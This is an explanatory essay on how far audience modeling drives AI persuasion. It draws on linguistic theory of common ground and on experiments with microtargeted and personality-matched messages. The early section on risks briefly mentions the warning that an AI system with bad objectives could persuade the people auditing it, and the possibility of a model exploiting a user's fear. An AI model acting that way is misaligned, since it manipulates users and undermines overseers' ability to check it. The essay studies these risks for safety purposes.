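# Audience modeling and personalization in AI persuasion: how much they contribute and whether they can be removed

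## What audience modeling is, and what it would mean to separate it from persuasion

Audience modeling means forming and using an estimate of what a particular listener knows, believes, wants or is like. People do it whenever they talk, and so do large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Suppose a campaign has set up a model to argue for a tax on sugary drinks, and a retired nurse tells it that the tax would fall hardest on the poor families she used to treat. The model drops its general case and responds to that objection, with examples from the kind of ward she worked on. Later, the same model explains fractions to a nine-year-old who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. It starts with the child's mistake rather than with common denominators, pointing out that 2/5 of a pizza is less than half a pizza, so adding a third to a half can't give 2/5.

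The model did roughly the same thing both times. It read a reply, estimated what was keeping the person from reaching the conclusion, and chose its next sentence accordingly. Most people would welcome that in a tutor, but fewer would welcome it in a political campaigner that can hold a million conversations at once. This raises the question of whether a developer could remove the adaptation that helps a model persuade while keeping what helps it teach.

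Several fields have terms for parts of audience modeling. In linguistics, *audience design* is a speaker's adjustment of wording and content to a particular listener, and *common ground* is what speaker and listener both know and know that they share. For example, once the nurse has mentioned her old patients, the model can write "those families" and she will understand. In education, a *learner model* is a tutor's estimate of what a student knows and misunderstands. The broadest term is *user model*, which covers any information about the current user that a system holds or infers, whether in a written profile or inside the AI model.

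### Why anyone worries about it

Governments and AI developers now treat persuasion as a capability to watch. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study with the UK government's AI Security Institute, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were better than even champion debaters at changing strangers' minds. They warn that campaigns using the best models could defeat rivals with stronger cases, and that an AI system with bad objectives could persuade the people auditing it. Google's protocol for severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), includes a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this threshold when it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google labels the threshold exploratory and calls the research behind it nascent.

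Persuasion isn't bad in itself. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts using facts to help people choose in their own interest with exploiting their emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. Knowing the audience can serve either purpose. For example, a model that detects that a patient is frightened can slow down and explain, or exploit the fear.

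There's also a decent case that the danger is smaller than feared. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, but a chatbot can't force anyone to have one. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the hard part is getting people's attention.

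### Where the information comes from

A model can get information about its user from four sources. The simplest is a supplied profile, a set of facts that somebody collected and gave to the model before the conversation. For example, the campaign might have bought the nurse's age, occupation and party registration.

Another source is memory of earlier sessions. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) describes a system that builds a human-readable memory of each user from long, messy chat histories and keeps updating it, which is in effect an explicit user model. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) deliberately separated the two sources. Its 992 participants sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot had a summary of their answers to an intake survey; for others, it had summaries of the previous days' conversations; and for the rest, it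 retained nothing between sessions.

A model can also infer traits from a user's writing, without anyone supplying them. For example, a user who spells "colour" with a u is probably not American. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) calls it implicit personalization when a model infers a user's background from such cues and tailors its answer accordingly.

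The remaining source is what the person says in the current conversation, such as the nurse's objection or the child's wrong sum. This seems the least sinister of the four, and it's the hardest to do without because a model needs it to hold a conversation.

Personalization means changing an output based on information, from any source, about the person who will receive it. Researchers haven't always used the word this way. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes findings on personalized persuasion as conflicting, and suggests this may be because some experimenters personalized on people's initial opinions and others on their demographics. It also cites an older scheme in which "personalization" covers only signaling that a message is meant for the recipient, while matching the content to the person has a separate name.

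### Targeting a trait and answering a reason

A persuader can use this information in two different ways. Trait-based targeting, usually called microtargeting in politics, chooses arguments from stable facts about a person, such as age, party or personality. Responsive counterargument answers the reasons and objections the person has stated in the conversation. A targeting system gives the nurse an argument about public health because a database lists her as a nurse, while a responsive system talks about poor families because she brought them up. Another retired nurse who worried about corner shops would get the same health argument from the targeting system but a different answer from the responsive one.

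Targeting relies on a guess about what people with a given label care about, and that guess can be wrong even when the label is right. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) found that when two models, Qwen3 and Gemini, were told a user was "disagreeable", they mirrored the hostility and user satisfaction collapsed. An agent that had no label but adapted to cues in the dialogue did better than a neutral agent, even with users whose assigned trait hardly showed. With introverted users, it won 62% of comparisons and lost 30%. These were task-oriented dialogues with no attempt to change anyone's politics, so the result is weak evidence about persuasion, but it shows that an agent can have a trait label without adapting well to the person, and vice versa.

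A model can use either a supplied profile or the conversation itself for both targeting and responding. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. In the first, "personalization" meant giving the model each participant's initial attitude score and their written explanation of that attitude. This supplied profile contained mostly reasons, so the model could start answering objections from its first message. A model can also start targeting during a conversation. For example, if a user mentions in passing that she used to be a nurse, it can switch to arguments aimed at nurses.

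Adapting to a person's circumstances falls somewhere between adapting to their traits and answering their objections. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI recommended particular stocks from a set of comparably good ones. Participants moved further toward its recommendation when it tied its case to their own circumstances, although it added no new evidence. Matching their conversational style had no effect. The link to their circumstances made an existing argument feel relevant, but participants didn't rate the advice as any better.

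### Measuring persuasion

The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between people whom someone tried to persuade and a control group. Suppose 200 people rate their support for the sugar tax from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk with a model that argues for the tax, while the other half have a chat about something unrelated. Afterwards the first group averages 61 and the control group 52, so the persuasive effect is 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points. The control group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as people shifting their answer because they were asked twice.

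If another group's model also receives each person's age, party and occupation, and that group averages 61.5, the extra half point is the targeting gain. This is the additional persuasive effect of a tailored message over the best message given to everyone. A comparison with a weaker generic message would overstate the gain.

Even a real gain from personalization might not come from the fit between message and person, because messages written for a particular person may just be more vivid. Experimenters can check this with false targeting, which means tailoring a message to attributes the reader does not have. If an argument written for a young farmer persuades the nurse as much as a correctly tailored one, the gain did not come from the fit.

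A persuader might also succeed by supplying many facts, without knowing anything about the listener. The usual measure is information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. It is the main alternative to audience modeling as an explanation of why these systems persuade.

### Why "no profile" doesn't mean "no audience model"

Blinding a model means preventing it from receiving, inferring or using facts about the user. Most experiments that compare a "personalized" model with a "non-personalized" one only withhold a profile of the user, which is much weaker than blinding.

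In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalization added only 0.43 points on average. This figure measures what a profile adds on top of a conversation, since the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns on average and the model without a profile still read every message the participant typed. Information about the individual may contribute little to persuasion, or it may contribute a lot, with a few turns of conversation supplying most of that information. Blinding the model to the individual would reduce persuasion little in the first case and a lot in the second, but the comparison can't show which is true.

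The same gap appears outside persuasion research. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline with no user context, in which the model answers the question directly. This is sensible for studying profiles and stored memories, but the question's wording can still give clues about who asked it.

Models do pick up such clues. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) read estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of an open-source chatbot during conversations. When they changed these estimates, the chatbot's answers changed. It at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights. Nobody had programmed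 the chatbot to model its users, and the user would have had no way of noticing that it did.

A few experiments have done more than withhold a profile. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) instructs its non-personalized model to keep its information generic, which is meant to limit the use of personal facts as well as their supply. To limit inference, Akbulut and colleagues told their personalized models to use the information they had but not to speculate about further attributes. In both cases the model still receives everything the user writes, so researchers need to test whether it follows the instructions.

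An AI system could in principle be blinded to its audience completely, but this would require withholding even the user's words, so the system could no more respond to the reader than a leaflet can. Any practical proposal has to specify which information to withhold and which uses of information to prevent.

### The two questions

We can measure how much persuasion a model loses when it is blinded, and how much teaching and explanation it loses as well. If P is the persuasive effect of the ordinary model and P′ that of the blinded one, the share of persuasion lost is (P − P′)/P. The same formula works for teaching if P and P′ are how much more students learn from each model than from a control lesson. To continue with invented numbers, suppose blinding cuts the sugar-tax effect from 9 points to 3 and the gain on a fractions test from 12 points to 11. The model would then have lost two thirds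 of its persuasive effect and one twelfth of its teaching effect.

Audience modeling would be separable if a developer could remove it and make the model much less persuasive but only slightly worse at useful tasks such as teaching. This is only one of four possible results.

| Persuasion lost | Teaching lost | What it would mean for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Much | Little | Separable: blinding makes the model safer at small cost |
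| Much | Much | A trade: each gain in safety costs some usefulness |
| Little | Little | Blinding is cheap, but does almost nothing about persuasion |
| Little | Much | Blinding makes a worse tutor that persuades about as well as before |

If both losses are large, a developer might still turn off audience modeling only in some conversations, such as those about elections, and keep it on for homework help. That would require a way to tell the two kinds of conversation apart, which is difficult when a student asks for help with an essay on the sugar tax, because the request is both political and homework.

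If persuasion barely drops, the developer has to find other ways to reduce it. One is to instruct the model to give only accurate information, which does not depend on who is listening. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, where models argued for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans. The instruction sharply reduced the models' power to promote the theories. The models could also lower belief in conspiracies, so even with the best outcome in the table, a developer who makes a model less persuasive across the board should expect it to become worse at talking people out of false beliefs.

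The answers may well differ by source of information. A developer can delete the nurse's purchased profile without losing the child's wrong sum. Deleting the nurse's objection while keeping the child's sum looks much harder, because both reach the model as messages that show where the person disagrees.

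## Linguistic theory: how far fluent language depends on a model of the listener

Linguists and psychologists were studying how speakers adapt to listeners decades before chatbots existed, and their findings are relevant to blinding. If producing ordinary, fluent sentences requires a detailed picture of the particular listener, a language model that lacks one will be bad at everything, including teaching. Developers have more room to remove information if a rough picture of a typical listener is mostly enough.

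### What speakers take for granted

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1967 that speakers and listeners cooperate. He thought that speakers try to follow four maxims: be informative but not too informative, have evidence for what you say, be relevant, and be orderly (Clark and Bangerter, 2004, *Changing ideas about reference*). Following just the first maxim requires some estimate of what the listener knows. "The sugar tax starts in April" is informative to a shopkeeper who hasn't heard, but not to the official who set the date.

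*Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) argues that speakers design each utterance for specific listeners, and that listeners rely on this to understand it. Suppose Anne mentions "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre. Pierre met lots of men yesterday, but he knows that Anne knows about only one of them, Jacques. He assumes that she chose words she expected him to work out, so he concludes that she means Jacques. Clark and Murphy call Pierre's premise the design assumption.

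They illustrate it with an experiment on the Stanford campus. An experimenter handed students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan with his budget director, David Stockman, and asked about "this man" without indicating which. When the question was "You know who this man is, don't you?", students answered that it was Reagan. When it was "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 thought "this man" was Reagan. The students were reasoning about what the experimenter expected of them, but neither they nor the experimenter needed to know anything personal about the other. It was enough that everybody knows Reagan is more famous than Stockman.

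It's hard to say what it takes for two people to share a piece of knowledge. Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, imagine that Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is on at the Roxy cinema tonight. A later edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it. Ann then sees the correction and his circle, but Bob doesn't know she has. Ann now knows which film is on, and she knows that Bob knows. Yet if she asks him about "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", he'll probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, because he thinks she still believes that film is showing.

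Adding another layer (Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows) fixes this case, but Clark and Marshall construct a new mishap for every layer they add. Ann would apparently have to check an infinite list of conditions before using a phrase that people choose in a few seconds.

Their solution is that she doesn't check the list. She looks for one piece of evidence that would justify all of it, such as having read the correction together with Bob. More exactly, two people mutually know a proposition p if there is some state of affairs G, the basis, that meets these conditions:

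1. Both have reason to believe that G holds.
2. G indicates to both that each has reason to believe it.
3. G indicates to both that p.

In the textbook example, two people look at a candle on the table between them and at each other, which gives them a basis for mutual knowledge that the candle is there. Audience modeling therefore takes much less reasoning than the paradox suggests. Ann doesn't have to simulate Bob's mind several layers deep if she remembers what happened in front of both of them and can assume he was paying attention.

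### Communal and personal common ground

Two people's common ground can come from the groups they belong to or from what they have experienced together. Communal common ground is what members of a group know and expect each other to know. In Clark and Marshall's example, once Ann and Bob recognize each other as educated Americans, each can assume the other has heard of George Washington. Personal common ground is what two people have seen, done or said together. Once Ann has told Bob that she bought a candle yesterday, she can call it "the candle." Speakers often combine the two kinds, as when Ann adds that "the wick" had broken off. Bob knows from the conversation which candle she means, and he knows that candles have wicks because that is common knowledge.

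The retired nurse from the sugar-tax conversation shares both kinds of common ground with a chatbot. It can say "triage" to her because nurses know the word, and "those families" because she has mentioned them. A conversation supplies both kinds, since people reveal what sort of person they are as they talk, but a purchased profile can supply only the communal kind.

Speakers infer communal common ground from the group they think a listener belongs to, so the inference fails when the listener isn't typical of that group. Bell (1984), in *Language style as audience design*, describes an experiment in which Thai speakers talked to two people who both spoke standard Thai, one ethnically Thai and the other ethnically Chinese. With the Chinese listener, the speakers shifted toward Chinese-influenced vowels, which made their speech less like the listener's own.

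Bell's main claim is that a person's style is chiefly a response to the audience. His best evidence comes from New Zealand radio, where the same newscasters read the news on two stations that shared studios. All four whose speech he charts used more standard pronunciations of the *t* between vowels on the station with the higher-status audience. The topic and setting were the same and no listener could talk back, so the newscasters were adapting to an audience they had to imagine.

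The linguist Nikolas Coupland recorded a travel agent's assistant adapting her speech to clients she could hear. With clients from lower occupational classes than her own, she moved on average 55% of the way from her usual pronunciation to theirs. Bell points out that she had a strong motive, because her job was to win business. He also supposes, without having measured it, that she used much the same "house style" with everyone for the first two or three exchanges before adapting to the actual client.

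All this evidence concerns pronunciation, which is very different from choosing an argument. Sounding like the listener may not persuade them either. In the stock-picking experiment described earlier, matching people's conversational style had no effect, and Bell cites findings that listeners can take too much convergence as patronizing or ingratiating. But his study does show that competent speakers assume a typical listener when they have no better information, and refine that assumption when they do.

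### Grounding: finding out instead of knowing in advance

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate this refining with a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". In Clark and Brennan's account, Alan hasn't managed to ask his question until Barbara shows that she has understood it.

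Every contribution therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood, which might be an "uh huh", a fitting reply or continued attention. Grounding is the process by which speaker and listener reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argue that a speaker and listener try to minimize their joint effort, so a quick, imperfect phrase that the listener can query often works better than a carefully designed one. One speaker in their studies had to identify an abstract figure and tried "the person ice skating that has two arms?" He used a questioning tone because he couldn't tell whether his partner would recognize the figure from that description, and only his partner's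 reply could settle it.

Replies can replace a lot of advance knowledge about the listener, which may be why a profile added so little to persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A speaker without a profile can start by assuming a typical listener and adjust to the replies, but has to keep guessing if there are none.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned Grice's idea of being informative into equations. Researchers now call the resulting three-step model the Rational Speech Acts model.

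The first is a literal listener, L0. If an utterance u is true of n possible meanings, L0 gives each of them a probability of 1/n and every other meaning a probability of zero.

The second is a speaker who wants to convey a meaning w and chooses u with a probability proportional to

exp(α × (log L0(w | u) − cost(u)))

The term log L0(w | u) is higher when the literal listener is more likely to infer w from u. The cost is the effort of saying u, which can be greater if u is long, for example. The number α sets how reliably the speaker picks the wording with the highest score. At zero the choice is random, and at high values the speaker almost always picks that wording.

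The third is a listener who hears u and infers what the speaker meant. This listener gives each meaning a probability proportional to its prior probability times the probability that the speaker would say u to express it.

Suppose the possible referents are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, all words take equal effort to say, and α is 1. If a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue", the literal listener assigns the right object a probability of 1/2. If the speaker says "circle", that probability is 1. The speaker therefore says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally informative, so the speaker uses each half the time. If all the objects were equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "blue" should favor the blue square over the blue circle by 1/2 to 1/3, or 60% to 40%, because someone who meant the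 circle would probably have said "circle".

Frank and Goodman tested this on 745 people in the United States, who saw three objects and placed bets. One group bet on which word a speaker would use, and the equations' predictions correlated with their bets at 0.98. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. A third group made the same bets without knowing the word, which measured how much each object stood out. When the researchers combined this measure with the speaker equation, the resulting predictions correlated with the second group's bets at 0.99. The correlation was still 0.87 without the easy cases, where the prediction was 0 or 100.

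Frank and Goodman assume that the speaker and listener share a vocabulary and see the same objects. They told participants only to imagine talking to "someone". A generic listener was therefore enough to predict people's choices almost perfectly, though there is little to know about a listener in a game with three colored shapes.

The model can represent differences between listeners by giving each one their own L0. Suppose a speaker wants to say that the sugar tax takes a larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's. An economist would call the tax "regressive". A listener who has never met the term might take it to mean any of four things: that the tax hits the poor hardest, that it hits the rich hardest, that it takes the country backward, or that it shrinks over time. This listener reaches the intended meaning with probability 1/4. A plain-words explanation works for both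 this listener and an economist, but it takes longer to say, so it gets a cost of 0.5 and the technical term a cost of zero.

| | Listener knows "regressive" | Listener doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "regressive" | log 1 − 0 = 0 | log 0.25 − 0 = −1.39 |
| Score of the plain explanation | log 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 | log 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Chance of saying "regressive" if α = 1 | 62% | 29% |
| Chance of saying "regressive" if α = 4 | 88% | 3% |

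The best wording here depends only on whether the listener knows the word "regressive", since the speaker, the tax and the message are the same for both listeners. The speaker could learn this from a profile, infer it from how the person writes, or use the word and see whether the person asks what it means.

### Do speakers really do this?

People may talk well without doing much of this reasoning. The best-known evidence is a 1996 experiment by William Horton and Boaz Keysar, described in *Common Ground*, a University of Edinburgh teaching page on pragmatics. Participants described an object, such as a triangle, to a partner who could see a second, smaller triangle in only some trials. Calling the target "the big triangle" makes sense only if the partner can see both. With unlimited time, speakers said "big" only when the partner could see the smaller triangle. Under time pressure, they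 no longer took account of what the partner could see.

Horton and Keysar's explanation is that speakers produce an egocentric first draft, based on what they themselves know, and then correct it for the listener if they have enough time and attention. Trying harder doesn't necessarily help. In a 2012 study that the Edinburgh page also covers, Wardlow Lane and Liersch offered speakers points or cash for keeping a hidden object secret from their partner. The incentive made speakers more likely to give the object away with a word like "big".

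Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, give a different reason to doubt that speakers model listeners much. They argue that two people in conversation come to represent language in the same way at many levels through a largely automatic process. For example, someone who has just heard a passive sentence is more likely to produce one. If this happens often enough, the two will use the same words and think about the topic in similar ways, without either estimating what the other knows. In a reply to their critics, Pickering and Garrod defended a minimal role for "other modeling".

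One of those critical commentaries, by Brennan and Metzing (2004), objected that the theory ignores evidence that people flexibly adapt their language processing to specific partners. After two people settle on a short label for a picture, either of them will go back to a longer description when describing it to a newcomer. Automatic repetition can't easily explain this, because the speaker has just been using the short label. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The Role of Perspective in Identifying Domains of Reference*, also found that listeners used the difference between shared and private information from the earliest moments of working out what a speaker meant.

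Ordinary memory may explain part of this adaptation. Horton later found effects of associations between particular partners and words, such as one partner and "banjo". According to the University of Edinburgh page, this suggests that general-purpose memory makes information linked to a person easier to retrieve. A speaker could then use the right label with the right partner without consulting an explicit record of what they share.

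The evidence looks solid that speakers adapt to specific partners, and that doing so takes effort and often fails. The failures are mild. A listener who hears "the big triangle" while looking at a single triangle will still pick the right one. People can therefore speak fluently for long stretches with a poor model of their listener, at least when the two have similar knowledge and the listener can ask if something goes wrong.

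A language model may adapt to its user partly in the same way. It generates each word from the whole conversation so far, so once the nurse has written "those families", it can reuse the phrase whether or not it has inferred anything about her. This is one reason to expect that removing an explicit user model would leave much of the adaptation in place.

### Do language models build common ground?

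Early chatbots skipped much of the grounding that people do. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligoric and colleagues (2023) compiled a set of "grounding acts", including clarifying questions, and built classifiers to detect them in model output. They contrasted models with mental health supporters, who may spend several turns checking what a person means before offering help. They argued that people construct common ground carefully while developers train models to act directly on commands, and they called this discrepancy the grounding gap.

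The gap hasn't closed. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave models questions with more than one reasonable interpretation. The models often recognized the ambiguity when asked about it, but when simply asked to answer, they overwhelmingly picked one interpretation and answered that. They asked clarifying questions even less often when given retrieved documents. This loosely resembles the hidden triangle, in that having extra information made the speaker less inclined to check with the listener.

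Asking more clarifying questions can reduce a model's wrong assumptions but also lower its accuracy. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compared several strategies in conversations with a simulated user. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, models with no special strategy made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and reached 63.5% accuracy. Asking for clarification cut wrong assumptions to 0.28, but it more than doubled conversation length, from 1.9 to 4.2, and accuracy fell to 59.8%. Many of the clarifying questions were repetitive or irrelevant. A more selective method, DisPO, reduced wrong assumptions only to 0.68, but conversations stayed short and accuracy rose slightly, to 64.7%. The pattern was similar on a second set of questions, where DisPO had the highest accuracy of the five strategies.

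These results fit the principle Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed for people, since a question is worth asking only if it saves more work than it creates. Real users might lose patience sooner than simulated ones, or they might give more helpful answers.

Models also have trouble with common ground that partners build up over time. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) tested vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, on conversations in which pairs of people worked out how to refer to images. Human overhearers are at a disadvantage too, because they can't check their understanding with the speaker. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) concludes that even when models take part in the conversation, they establish references differently from people.

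A model may still estimate who its user is without asking, as the chatbot that Chen and colleagues studied did. But the models in these studies were weak at the interactive part of audience modeling. People still found such systems useful, since the most likely reading of a question is usually the right one.

### When a generic listener is enough

The "regressive" example shows how much a speaker gains from modeling each listener. Suppose half of the audience knows the term. A speaker who can tell who knows it uses "regressive" with them and the plain explanation with everyone else, for an average score of (0 − 0.5)/2 = −0.25. A speaker who can't tell does best to give everyone the plain explanation, which scores −0.5. Knowing the listener therefore raises the average score by 0.25, a difference calculated in the same way as the targeting gain. If only one person in ten knows the term, the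 tailored average is −0.45 and the advantage falls to 0.05.

Knowing the individual listener thus helps little when listeners are alike, or when one wording suits them all with little inconvenience. Newspaper reporters get no immediate feedback from readers, so they picture the kind of person who buys the paper and briefly explain each technical term the first time they use it. Readers who already know the term lose a second or two. Chatbots could handle much of what people ask in the same way, including summaries and factual questions. Even then, the writer needs some listener in mind to decide which terms to explain.

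The generic approach takes more words when listeners need different content. A child who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has added the numerators and added the denominators. Another child might find the common denominator correctly and then forget to change the numerators. A lesson for both has to cover both mistakes, and a lesson for a whole class may have to cover ten, most of which any given child hasn't made. A tutor can tell from a single wrong answer which mistake to address.

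## Experiments with single messages tailored to the reader

Single messages are a cleaner test than conversations of how much a profile of the reader adds to persuasion. In a conversation, even a model without a profile learns about the person from what they type. The writer of a single message gets no replies, so any knowledge of the reader has to come from another source.

### When tailoring can help

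Tailoring helps only if people differ in which message persuades them most, not just in how easily they are persuaded. If a message about children's teeth is the most persuasive one for both parents and non-parents, a campaign for a sugar tax should send it to everyone, even if it changes parents' views three times as much.

Let e(i, m) be the number of points by which message m moves person i. Then

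targeting gain = average over i of [max over m of e(i, m)] − max over m of [average over i of e(i, m)]

The first term is the average effect if each person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the effect of the best single message. If one message is best for everyone, the two are equal and the gain is zero.

Suppose the campaign has two messages, and half of its readers are parents. Message A, about children's teeth, moves parents by 6 points and other readers by 2. Message B, about money for local clinics, moves parents by 2 points and other readers by 5.

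| Strategy | Parents | Other readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone gets B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Everyone gets the right message | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| The campaign's labels are right 75% of the time | 5 | 4.25 | about 4.6 |
| Everyone gets the wrong message | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Perfect targeting gains 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 points. If the campaign mislabels one person in four, parents move by 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 points on average and other readers by 4.25, so the gain shrinks to about 0.6. If fewer than 57% of the labels are right, the campaign would do better to send everyone A.

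Matched messages outperform mismatched ones by 3.5 points, more than twice the targeting gain. An experiment that compares the two can therefore make tailoring look much more valuable than it is to a campaign that could have sent everyone message A. Several well-known experiments make this comparison.

There's some reason to expect only small gains from tailoring political messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites a body of research in which persuasive political messages affect people in broadly similar ways whatever their demographic traits. If that's right, the best message for one group will usually be the best for the others too.

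### Choosing among pretested messages

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested messages in advance and used machine learning to pick messages for different kinds of people. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they randomly assigned over 5,000 people to a control group or one of three strategies. The first strategy chose each person's message by traits such as age, gender and party, the second picked at random from the same messages, and the third gave everyone the message that had done best in the pretests. The formula requires the third strategy as a comparison, but most later experiments lack it.

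Microtargeting outperformed both alternatives, but the size of its advantage varied a lot between the two main policies. The advantage was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

Targeting on several attributes at once, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than targeting on one. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". He meant targeting on several attributes, since he added that a single attribute gave just as much advantage. A developer who blinded a model to everything about users except their party might therefore leave the whole gain in place.

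Pretesting also gives a campaign measurements of how each group responded. A language model told to tailor a message to a profile usually lacks these measurements, so its message is a guess at what will work.

### Personality matching, and what ratings measure

The early evidence that language models can guess what will appeal to a reader came mostly from studies of personality. In 2024 the psychologist Sandra Matz and her colleagues published four studies in which GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals for people with particular traits. For example, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advertisement for outgoing people and another for reserved people. Participants who scored higher on extraversion tended to prefer the version for outgoing people. Participants also tended to prefer advertisements matched to their openness to experience, but not those matched to their agreeableness.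 Of 33 such tests across the four studies, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

Most of these tests compared matched messages with mismatched ones, but the last study included a generic alternative. ChatGPT wrote an advertisement for each of 297 people based on their most extreme trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who first saw the personalized version rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated a generic one, and said they would spend $117 more. For Nike sneakers, neither difference was significant. The generic advertisements came from a one-line prompt, and nobody had tested them to find the best, so these figures may overstate the gain from targeting.

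Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied the personality trait of openness. They first asked 440 people, then 804 more, to rate ten real political advertisements from Facebook. They scored each advertisement on how well it should appeal to open people, and measured mismatch as the distance between that score and the reader's openness. Each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08 on a five-point scale. They then had language models rewrite advertisements in high-openness and low-openness versions, and showed each participant one of the two. The effect of mismatch was 0.01 for GPT-3's versions, which was not quite statistically significant, and 0.03 for ChatGPT's.

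These effects are tiny. Simchon and colleagues reply that tiny effects add up, and calculate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. They count someone as persuaded if that person's rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of the scale. Nobody measured whether these people changed their minds about the policy or the party.

A rating measures what readers think of a message, which can easily differ from its effect on their opinions. The nurse might admire a well-written appeal for the sugar tax and still oppose the tax, or find a list of figures dull and still become less sure of her view. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that ratings of a message may overestimate its success, because people give socially desirable answers or respond to a hypothetical situation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments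 on charitable giving in which an agent's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

Simchon and colleagues defend their measure with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and measures of attitudes or intentions. Ratings therefore account for only about 17% of the variation in those outcomes. That link seems too weak to support conclusions about differences of a few hundredths of a point.

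Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suspects that campaigns lose much more by running the wrong advertisements, which in the example above would be like sending everyone B. Campaign staff tend to be younger and more political than swing voters, and they are bad at discounting their own reactions.

The advantage from personality matching, whatever its size, doesn't seem to depend on secrecy. In one of the studies by Matz and her colleagues, the matching effects largely persisted after participants learned that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result from three studies with warning popups.

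### Giving GPT-4 a profile

Hackenburg and Margetts measured attitudes directly, in an experiment with 8,587 Americans. They asked each participant for ten facts, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words for one of four policy positions. For the accurate targeting group, GPT-4 received between one and nine of the reader's attributes, with instructions to use them without revealing that it had them. For the false targeting group, the attributes were wrong. A third group read a generic argument, and a control group read nothing. The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were as follows.

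| Issue | Accurate targeting | Generic message | False targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average (weighted by precision) | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). The 95% interval for the gain from tailoring, calculated from that P-value, runs from about −3.6 to +0.9 points. The result is compatible with a small gain but hard to reconcile with a large one.

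Hackenburg and Margetts call the generic version the "best message", which is a little misleading. GPT-4 wrote it without a profile of the reader, and nobody picked it from a set of candidates. If they had pretested several generic messages and used the most persuasive one, tailoring would probably have looked worse.

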